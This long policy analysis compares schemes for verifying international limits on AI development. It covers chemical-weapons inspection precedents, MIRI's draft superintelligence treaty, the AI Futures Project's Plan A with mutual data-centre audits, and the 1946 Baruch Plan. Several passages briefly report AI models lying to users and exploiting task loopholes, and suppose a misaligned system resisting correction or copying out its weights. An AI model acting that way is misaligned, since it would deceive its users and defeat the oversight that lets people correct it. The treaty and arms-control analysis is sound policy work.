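The closest precedent for inspecting private industry on this scale is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. It bans chemical weapons, but companies use some of the same ingredients in products such as plastics, inks and pesticides. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a permanent body in The Hague, employs the inspectors and visited about 240 industrial sites a year before the pandemic.

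The Chemical Weapons Convention places dangerous chemicals in three lists, called schedules, and the rules for companies depend on the schedule. A plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals, which have few commercial uses, gets at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection that can last up to 96 hours. A plant that produces Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in large quantities, gets 120 hours' notice of an inspection that can last up to 24 hours. An AI agreement could likewise reserve its most demanding checks for the largest groups of chips.

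Companies are not parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so each government has to pass laws that bind them. A 1998 American law lets a company insist on a warrant, lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. If every member claimed such exceptions, inspections would be much less useful. American AI companies and their customers would probably ask for similar protection.

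Many of the rules on managed access suit a data centre. During a challenge inspection, a host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, and limit inspectors to some of the rooms, which they choose at random. It may also restrict chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. The rule that lets a host log off computer systems would not work in a data centre, because the computers there are what inspectors need to check, rather than incidental as they are in a chemical plant.

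Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state may not refuse, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land and may then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the agreed perimeter.

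No state has ever used its right to demand a challenge inspection, even though the United States has accused Russia of keeping a chemical weapons programme. A government that demands one may have to reveal its intelligence, and it will look foolish if the team finds nothing. It may also fear that the other state will demand an inspection in return. The right may have deterred some violations, but nobody can measure that.

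The timetable would be too slow for AI. Five days could pass between the minimum notice and the deadline for access, enough time for the site in the example to perform 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. The host must log the vehicles that leave during the delay, but a trained model could be sent out over a network.

### Access rights for the visit

An agreement could combine rules from the chemical, nuclear and missile inspections in terms like these:

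| Subject | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Notice | Inspectors announce their arrival 24 hours ahead, name the site after landing and reach it within nine hours. Once they name it, no chip may leave and the operator must preserve all logs. |
| Named inspectors | Each side reviews a list in advance. It may reject individuals, but no more than a fifth of the list, and nobody on a team that has already announced a visit. |
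| Permitted tools | Inspectors bring only equipment on an agreed list. The host examines it first and keeps any device that has handled secret data. |
| Protected areas | The operator may cover screens, papers and designs. It may close a room only if inspectors can confirm in another way that no significant number of chips is inside. |
| Handling of data | Logs and reruns stay in the host country, in a room with two locks. The team leaves with a signed record of counts and yes-or-no results. |
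| Disputes | Both sides record a disagreement before the team leaves. The operator has 48 hours to explain it, and inspectors seal the disputed equipment and records until then. |

Under these terms, at most 33 hours pass between the first notice and the team's arrival. The site in the example would need about 69 hours to perform 10²⁵ operations, so it could not start and finish a run of that size before the team arrived. Cameras and network taps would have to cover the time between visits.

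The limit on rejecting inspectors is a response to Iran's decision in 2023 to bar several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state already cannot remove an inspector from a team after receiving notice of the visit.

Inspectors could check a closed room by measuring how much electricity it uses. A room that draws 20 kilowatts, for example, can run no more than about 20 H100s at full load. This method won't work for a large military hall, where the two sides would have to agree on a narrower check, such as counting covered racks, or leave the hall out of the agreement.

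The rule on disputes leaves open who decides whether the operator's explanation is good enough. That would depend on whether the inspectors work for the rival government or for an international secretariat. Either way, refusing to admit the inspectors should itself count as a breach, since otherwise a state with something to hide would do better to refuse than to let them find it.

The agreement would also have to set the number of visits. One a month to each of 100 sites this size would mean 1,200 a year, five times as many as the OPCW made to the whole chemical industry. Inspectors can use sampling theory to work out how much each extra visit improves the chance of detection, but governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted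 seven. Neither side based its number on seismology, and they did not agree on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that inspectors would have had to check.

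## A draft treaty with a technical body led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would give the United States and China most of the power to inspect and to rule on disputes. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the draft treaty in November 2025. Its fifteen articles borrow heavily from nuclear, missile and chemical weapons treaties.

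### A halt until superintelligence is safe

The treaty would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It legally defines superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a finished system against that definition, so the treaty limits the steps that lead to such a system. Training above the limits without permission counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

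The authors think the halt might have to last for decades. It could end once researchers had spent years successfully solving problems of alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals people intend. The authors would also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop the technology.

The proposal rests on the belief that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction, a view that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue for in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train a model's billions of weights rather than writing its goals directly, and nobody can tell from the weights how the model will behave in unfamiliar situations. Models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. A far more capable system with the wrong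 goals might be able to stop people from correcting it, so there might be no second attempt.

The paper proposing the treaty argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Most respondents put the risk lower, and someone who thinks the risk is very small will find the treaty's burdens hard to justify.

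This belief also affects how well the treaty would hold. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state is tempted to cheat when its gain from success, G, is large. If both governments thought a superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, G would be negative and neither would want to cheat. Abecassis, one of the four authors, compares the agreement to the defensive coalitions that former enemies have formed against a common threat. But a government that expected to control its own superintelligence would see an enormous gain from cheating, and inspections would have to be good enough to stop it.

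### Two governments and a technical body

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which sets policy and appoints the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body. This body runs the treaty day to day. Its divisions track chips, check how data centres use them, oversee the limits on research, collect information and test new models. The body also updates the treaty's technical limits. In an emergency, the Director-General can change the main technical limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

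The Council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, would have given the two governments much less control.

| | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones | The United States and China at first |
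| Approving a challenge inspection | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Other member states | One vote each in a yearly conference | No vote |
| Monitoring of AI chips | By an international agency | By the member states, which the technical body coordinates |
| Information about declared training runs | The agency keeps it confidential unless it finds a violation | The United States and China receive it |

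The earlier draft resembles the IAEA, while the later one is closer to the INF Treaty. According to the paper, the two leading AI powers would insist on verifying compliance for themselves, and a small council can adapt the rules quickly. The council can do so only while its members agree.

Other countries could attend a review conference every three years and join Council debates by invitation, but the Council could amend the treaty for them without their consent. More states might join the Council, each with its own veto, and negotiators would decide which. Under the proposal, Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does with the IAEA.

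The draft treaty does not specify who employs most of the technical body's staff, or whether they may take instructions from their own governments, which the IAEA's Statute forbids its own staff to do. However, each member state sends a representative to the research division, and the inspectors who approve training runs represent the United States and China.

### Limits on training

| Activity | Rule |
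|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, and approval by American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only in a declared and monitored site |

The technical body could make exceptions for such things as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests, unless a Council member objected.

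Many existing models exceed these limits. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) counts about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. People could keep using these models, but developers could not train new ones at that scale.

Before a training run in the monitored range, the developer has to show the technical body all its code and training data and estimate the FLOP the run will use. The body's staff read this material under supervision and may not take copies. American and Chinese inspectors then go to the site, check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and give written permission. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model's abilities look dangerous.

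Either government could therefore block a medium-sized training run anywhere in the coalition, including one by a company in the other country. The text sets no deadline for the inspectors and does not require them to give a reason. The earlier draft treated 30 days of silence as approval, though the agency could extend the period.

### Every cluster above 16 chips

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to move all clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites and register them. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and the state would update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until the technical body certified their destruction.

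Owners keep their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are. Smaller clusters may have to move to shared sites, and their owners would then use them remotely. The technical body also tracks new chips from the factory, and any factory where it cannot do this must stop making the chips.

The authors chose 16 partly because of the training limit. They assume a low-precision number format in which each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, more than twice the speed used in earlier examples. Sixteen chips would then need

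10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

or two years to reach the limit, whereas 1,000 chips would need 12 days. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a treaty could ignore clusters of up to 1,600 chips and have the same two years' protection.

The protection is weaker for existing models, because sixteen chips could reach the 10²³ FLOP limit on further training in about 73 days without appearing on the register.

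Such a low threshold would also greatly widen the search for hidden chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site would have to be over 600 times that size before outsiders could mostly detect it. Sixteen chips use only about 11 kilowatts, so satellites would not help. Governments would need sales records, interviews, informants and undercover operations in their own countries, and their rivals would have to trust that they had searched properly.

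The authors admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, but they say most AI chips are in a few large sites, which states could register almost immediately. One of their appendices gives states two years, rather than the treaty's 120 days, to register the smallest clusters. States would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. On that schedule, an unregistered cluster of 900 chips could complete seven banned training runs by day 100.

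### Whether anyone could verify a ban on research

Better training methods would gradually weaken the treaty's fixed limits. According to an estimate used in the proposal, the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in about four years, and anyone with 16 chips could then train it in a week.

The draft treaty restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. The technical body sorts this work into "controlled" research, which governments monitor, and "banned" research, which nobody may conduct, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains legal. Restricted research would be hard to distinguish from legal research on applications, because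 a method that lets a medical model learn from fewer scans might also let a general model learn from less text.

A restriction on research is harder to verify than a limit on chips. Inspectors can count chips and compare them with factory records, but a new algorithm may exist only in one person's notes. The draft treaty therefore relies mostly on watching people. Each state sets up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalises banned work. American and Chinese officials can interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers can get asylum, and an employer's secrecy agreement cannot stop them from reporting a violation.

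The number of people this would involve depends on how broadly the technical body defines who is covered. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the largest chip companies employ about a million people.

Monitoring training runs can reveal restricted research indirectly. If a developer's code contains a technique that isn't on the approved list, someone has probably done restricted research. If a permitted model performs much better than its size would suggest, methods have improved despite the ban. Neither sign would appear if a state kept its discoveries out of the runs it declares.

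The authors reply that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, and that intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project. They concede that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI undetected. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, another author, acknowledged that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

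Even a partly effective ban could be useful. If it halved the pace of improvement, the four years in the earlier example would become eight. To extend them to twenty, it would have to cut the pace to about a fifth, and a single breakthrough could shorten that period by several years. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of seven.

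### Vetoes and military strikes

Any member state can question another's compliance. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. By the paper's figures, 10,000 H100s could finish four banned training runs in five days.

The accuser can also request a challenge inspection. If the Council approves, the accused state must open the site within 24 hours, and officials from another member may search people and vehicles leaving the site before then. Both the accuser and the accused have to approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

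The weak point is that the Council must approve a challenge inspection unanimously, and nothing in the text excludes the accused state from the decision. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection on their own territory, leaving only routine monitoring at declared sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

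The same rule applies when the Council decides whether a state has violated the treaty. The Council can order a state to give up AI hardware and can call for sanctions, but the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself.

A state with "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions" without waiting for the Council. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, the state should try measures such as sanctions first. It has to explain its targets publicly and stop once the threat has gone, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterwards, again by consensus.

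If the United States and China accused each other, each might have to choose between doing nothing and attacking another nuclear power. The authors argue that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty permits, and that stating the rules openly strengthens deterrence and limits abuse. They cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but the strikes also left the IAEA unable to account for Iran's uranium.

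A state may leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but must first disable or hand over its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Neither leading power seems likely to do this. The proposal acknowledges that barriers to withdrawal are difficult to enforce, and suggests that the United States and China could install switches that let each shut down the other's chips.

### The costs the authors accept

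The version published in conference proceedings in July 2026 concedes that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets through verification.

The risk of leaks is greater than usual because the technical body must pass everything it receives, including the register of chips, to the United States and China unfiltered. According to the proposal itself, gathering chips into known sites makes them easier to disable. The treaty permits strikes on these sites, so each government would be giving its rival a list of targets. Sensitive sites could have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, but their locations would still be on the list.

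The authors also accept that a government could abuse its power to track researchers and control computing. They reply that the present course is more dangerous because it could give between one and ten people control of a superintelligence. This favors the treaty only if someone would otherwise build a superintelligence that people can control, whereas the surveillance would start as soon as the treaty took effect.

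The treaty may also be too lenient. It leaves existing chips in use to keep the benefits of current AI, so a state that broke away could start a banned training run at once. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay such a run by a decade or more. The drafters also assumed, in August 2025, that existing models could not do much to advance superintelligence research. If models can do such research, inspectors would have to check how people use them as well as how developers train them, which the drafters warn might become impossible.

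They do not expect governments to adopt the whole treaty soon. As a first step, they suggest that the United States and China jointly promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The two countries would then exchange information about their most powerful systems and announce large training runs in advance. Before any limit on training took effect, the two countries would also test ways of checking how data centres use their chips.

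## Plan A: American and Chinese auditors in each other's data centres

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed that the United States and China slow AI development together instead of halting it. Under its Plan A, companies keep training better models in data centres that the rival country audits, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal. The idea is old, but Plan A is far more detailed than most earlier proposals.

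### A recommendation told as a story

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and lose control of the result. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, described that scenario to Lawfare as a projection. *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) also goes year by year, but it presents its scenario as a recommendation and "the least bad plan we currently know of". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's researchers believe that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

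In the Plan A scenario, companies are on course to build superintelligence in 2030 until an American president offers China a deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the scenario has the American government make only good choices, while other governments have to behave believably, which includes cheating when it would benefit them. The writer of that introduction contributed some text to the scenario but isn't one of its named authors.

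A story like this can test whether the parts of a plan fit together, but it can't show that any government would adopt them. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the story's authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### From the chip factory to the audited site

The deal starts with the supply of new chips. The few companies that design or make AI chips, including Nvidia and Intel in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan, and Huawei and SMIC in China, could sell only to licensed customers. Auditors from both countries would check where the chips went.

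The two governments would also agree on where all existing chips are. They would then move those chips to licensed data centres, which Astral Codex Ten calls "whitesites", and send all new chips there too. Each country could send auditors to the other's sites.

Once each country can see how the other uses its chips, the two set a ceiling on how capable AI may become. From the early 2030s they raise it together, at the same rate. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train and sell models below the ceiling. The two countries stop raising the ceiling in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts. Researchers then use these systems to work on alignment, and the pause can continue past 2040 if alignment is still unsolved.

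Plan A sets this level on the view that guards and technical barriers could still contain such systems even if some had the wrong goals. According to Astral Codex Ten, the data centres' outside links would be so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. For the copy to take 20 years, the link could carry only about three kilobytes a second, roughly a page of text. That might be enough for a research site, but not for one that serves millions of customers.

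Change would still feel fast during the slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox report that in the scenario the economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by 2036–37.

### What the auditors see and who settles disputes

The auditors represent the two governments, like the American and Soviet officers who inspected each other's missile bases. Each country regulates its own companies, with no global regulator, and the other countries verify what those companies do.

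At a data centre, the auditors check that monitoring devices are in place and that nobody has tampered with them. The devices show both sides whether the chips are doing permitted work. AI companies would also have to publish how they train their models and what they are doing in their research clusters, but they could keep the weights and their customers' conversations private.

This openness would make inspections less sensitive. An auditor has no reason to steal a training method that the company must publish anyway.

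Plan A is much vaguer about disagreements. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no decision procedures, although it explains at length how each country could destroy the other's computing power. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined a possible result. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training technique, and its model seems slightly smarter. By the time American regulators raise the matter with India, companies elsewhere have copied the technique. Later tests suggest that it may make models more deceptive, but by then the president would have to threaten other countries to get it withdrawn.

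Kokotajlo expects hundreds of American and Chinese officials to be in constant contact, as American and Soviet staffs were during the Second World War. They could settle many practical questions that way. But the wartime allies had an enemy to defeat and a clear measure of success, while two AI regulators might sincerely disagree about whether a model is above the ceiling.

The plan's ultimate sanction is "mutually assured compute destruction". According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. The United States would also put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, while China would put its own in Canada. The threat might deter a government from abandoning the deal, but carrying it out would be far too drastic a response to an argument over one training technique.

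Other countries would follow the rules in return for a share of the wealth, data centres on their territory and access to the AI systems. Astral Codex Ten describes these countries as observers who don't quite have a vote. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the agreement would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Taiwan and the Netherlands could therefore ask for much more than observer status. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign states with their own interests.

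### What a search for chips would miss

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, this is because most of the chips are in data centres that are hard to hide because they are so large and use so much power, and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would help investigators trace the rest. Nobody has carried out such a search, so the figure is a prediction.

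Koopmanschap and Barten were less optimistic. They expected a million chips to remain missing, about 5% of the world's 20.2 million. Governments might find more of them because they could force companies to open their records.

The missing 1.5% would be slow. To do the same computation as the whole stock, it would need

1 ÷ 0.015 ≈ 67 times as long

A job that took all the world's chips a month would take the hidden ones more than five and a half years.

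But no project uses all the world's chips. One policy on Kokotajlo's list would require companies to reserve 80% of their computing for customers, leaving 20% for research and development. The hidden chips would take only about 13 times as long as that 20% to do the same work.

Even if the United States and China each hid 1.5% of their chips, the United States would have five times as much hidden computing as China, because it has five times as much in total.

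Worldwide, 1.5% of the stock is about 300,000 chips. If each performed like an H100 at 40% of full speed, together they could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a day and 10²⁷ FLOP, the loosest of the training limits in other proposals, in just over three months. A search this thorough would therefore not be enough to enforce any of those limits. Plan A can tolerate the gap better because legal projects would keep training larger models, and a hidden run of that size might produce nothing new to either country.

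According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade before its AI could improve itself rapidly and give its owner a decisive advantage. This is one reason the plan aims to finish alignment work within a decade or two. The risk would increase in the mid-2030s, when the legal projects would stop at the ceiling and a hidden one could continue.

### Better methods and new chips

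The factor of 67 assumes that everyone uses the same methods and that nobody gets new chips. Both assumptions would soon be wrong.

If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, the hidden chips can match what the whole stock could do at the start after

log 67 ÷ log r years

| Computing needed for the same ability | Years until 1.5% of the chips match the original stock |
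|---|---|
| Falls to a third each year (the estimate in MIRI's proposal) | 3.8 |
| Falls at half that pace, to 58% each year | 7.7 |
| Falls to two-thirds each year | 10.4 |
| Does not fall | Never |

These figures don't contradict the authors' estimate, because matching the original stock is not the same as building superintelligence. But they mean that a hidden project's speed depends heavily on how fast methods improve.

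New chips would help legal projects more than hidden ones, as long as the auditors in the chip factories did their job. If the legal stock of chips doubled every year and the hidden stock stayed the same, the hidden share would fall from 1.5% to less than 0.05% in five years. Some of the hidden chips would also wear out. A hidden project could copy published methods more easily than it could obtain new chips, so Plan A calls for most progress to come from more chips, with regulators holding back research into better methods.

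Making companies publish their methods would help a hidden project keep up, but it would also give companies less reason to pay for research that competitors could copy at once. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement replied that being first would still be valuable, and that new techniques might make models the public already has more dangerous. One commenter quoted a member of the team as conceding that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

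The reader who imagined the Indian case doubted that regulators could slow progress by more than half. The table gives less than eight years at half the present pace.

Another commenter wanted to stop researchers from sharing any methods, and to post Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. The objection was that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient method and could each use it secretly on a small number of chips. Sharing methods openly at least lets outside researchers judge how dangerous a new one is.

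### Whether the two governments would stay

Verification can show that a rival is keeping a deal, but it can't make either government want to continue. Astral Codex Ten cites the end of New START and the collapse of the Iran deal, and calls a similar breakdown the biggest risk of moving too slowly. Plan A treats the deal as unlikely to last for ever, so it proposes making good use of the time while it holds.

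Plan A's proponents think China would agree because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. One commenter objected that this treats China as a single person, when a deal that made ordinary citizens much richer might weaken the leaders who had to sign it. The reply was that those leaders would be in greater danger if the United States built superintelligence first.

That reply assumes a large American lead, but such a lead also gives the United States a reason to refuse the deal. Kokotajlo says Americans should want it anyway, because superintelligence could turn on its makers or help someone end democracy in the United States. Nuclear weapons pose far less of either danger to the country that owns them.

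In Coe and Vaynman's terms, fear of AI would reduce the gain from cheating but might not eliminate it. Another commenter argued that frightened governments would agree on a lower ceiling on capability, and each could still gain an advantage by secretly going a little above it. The gain would disappear only if a government thought that even a slightly more capable system would be too dangerous to use.

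Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. The United States wouldn't have to wait for a treaty, but it would have to accept restrictions before it had any guarantee from China.

### Devices that don't exist yet

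Astral Codex Ten says the monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years, while Harack and colleagues estimated five. Rodriguez and Cox put the cost of the first equipment in the single-digit billions of dollars, and think monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. For a $10 billion site, that is $10 million to $100 million, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

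The engineering is at an early stage. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports that researchers have mostly agreed on a minimum workable product but are still finishing their papers on its design. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the government coordinate building one fully verifiable data centre and fund research on verification. The possible failures that hardlyworking1 lists from the Plan A scenario, in *Executive summary*, include verification research proving harder than expected.

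Engineers are trying to reduce how much each side has to trust the other's equipment. Cankaya's outline combines devices beside the chips with a separate cluster that can send very little data out. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a design in which neither side has to trust any digital part that the other supplies. Several machines repeat the same calculations and compare the results, while physical monitoring protects the equipment. Both sides have to trust only a few analogue components, which are simple enough to inspect. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might eventually replace the repeated calculations.

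Such a design would make a device harder to rig, but the device would work only on chips connected to it. For other chips, each government would still depend on the other's declarations, its own intelligence and the auditors in the factories. It would also have to trust that its auditors had not been fooled or bribed.

A fault or a hacker could also interrupt the encrypted messages that keep chips running. In the scenario, AI can do most white-collar jobs by the mid-2030s, so an interruption could shut down much of a country's economy within hours, even if nobody had broken the deal.

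### More chips if the deal collapses

Plan A would encourage countries to build data centres while holding back research. If the deal failed, they would have far more computing power than when it began, perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much by Kokotajlo's estimate. They could then race to superintelligence much faster than if they had never made a deal.

Forethought compares these chips to dry tinder. How much they matter depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. If AI already had a 99% chance of causing human extinction, a faster race could hardly make things worse. But if the risk were 10% because a shortage of chips would prevent AI from improving itself very rapidly, the deal could raise the risk by ending that shortage.

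Plan A relies on the two countries' threat to destroy each other's data centres. If the deal ended and both lost the chips they had built under it, they would return roughly to where they started. Friedman doubts that this would be stable. Nuclear powers can hide some of their missiles, so they don't have to fire them at the first warning. Data centres in the open are easy targets, and a government that feared losing them, even because of a false alarm, might seize or attack the other side's first.

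Some readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement would avoid building the stockpile. One suggested restricting the supply of chips and letting methods improve more freely, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years. The AI Futures Project already counts this among about five plans that could compete with its own. Restricting supply would leave fewer chips for a new race, but hidden chips would make up a larger share of the total.

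Another reader proposed destroying the factories and their equipment to delay any new race by 10 to 20 years. A co-author replied that this might be at least as good as Plan A. The drawback was that a hidden project with 100,000 chips could become powerful in a world with almost no legal data centres, whereas it would matter little in a world full of them.

### Tracking chips and watching people

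A system that traces every AI chip to a licensed customer would also give two governments a list of who has advanced computing. They could use it to shut out political opponents or commercial rivals. Plan A offers some protection. Companies would publish their research but not their customers' conversations, and auditors would concentrate on large data centres, whereas MIRI's register would include every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. But officials who issue licences to prevent dangerous training could still refuse them for other reasons, and monitoring devices can't detect that.

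The monitoring would also extend beyond computing. Astral Codex Ten describes special economic zones, watched by all the parties, where AI could build factories and laboratories very quickly. The monitoring is meant to stop one country from outgrowing its rival or secretly developing biological weapons. Foreign auditors would then check much of the industrial economy.

The pressure to watch people would increase as training methods improved. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once a university's computers could train a dangerous model, a deal that required no trust would become impossible, because anyone might be hiding a few such machines. Stopping progress before that point might require what it calls authoritarian-seeming interventions. The plan instead aims to finish the work on alignment first, by about 2040. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research,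 so the plan depends on getting honest help from AI systems that nobody yet knows how to align.

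## Proposals for a joint AI laboratory

Under Plan A, competing companies do the dangerous work while foreign auditors watch them. Some researchers would rather have rival states do that work together and ban it everywhere else. In 1946 the United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear energy, after its advisers concluded that inspection alone could not control it.

### The atomic authority of 1946

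In early 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, asked five consultants to study the control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal led the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which the group produced, became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

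The consultants first looked for a workable inspection system, but gave up on inspection as the main safeguard because making reactor fuel and making bomb material involve largely the same steps. If governments owned the plants, each would fear that the others might convert theirs to make bomb material. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they were inspecting, because they could not search for a type of factory they did not know about. The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, and doubted that talented people would want such dreary work.

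That estimate looks high today. 300 inspectors working 200 days a year would supply 60,000 person-days, more than 20 times the IAEA's maximum for the large plutonium plant in the earlier example. But the consultants expected a nuclear arms race, and most countries the IAEA inspects are not in one.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would run every dangerous nuclear plant, do its own research, and own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. Inspectors would no longer have to guess what a government meant to do with a legal plant, because any dangerous plant outside the authority would be a violation.

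The United States would have to share its knowledge, and the consultants accepted that this would end its monopoly sooner. Acheson's committee estimated that sharing the information needed just to negotiate might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year.

### Why the plan failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to earlier presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added penalties for violations and insisted that no country be able to veto them. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he warned that a country seizing one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within a year. He wanted the plants spread around the world.

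The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted disarmament to come first. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. That November Stalin approved adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposals, but within the UN Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

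At the end of December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could go no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, notes that in August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American weapons either.

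In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The American and Soviet governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 American officials had lost any hope they had for the plan. One failure under these conditions doesn't prove that a joint authority could never work.

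In some ways, though, 1946 was a better time to try. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear technology was under government control and existed in only a few places, and that the world had just seen it destroy two cities. AI is already in wide commercial use. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly. The IAEA, founded 11 years after Baruch's speech, took that weaker approach.

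### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

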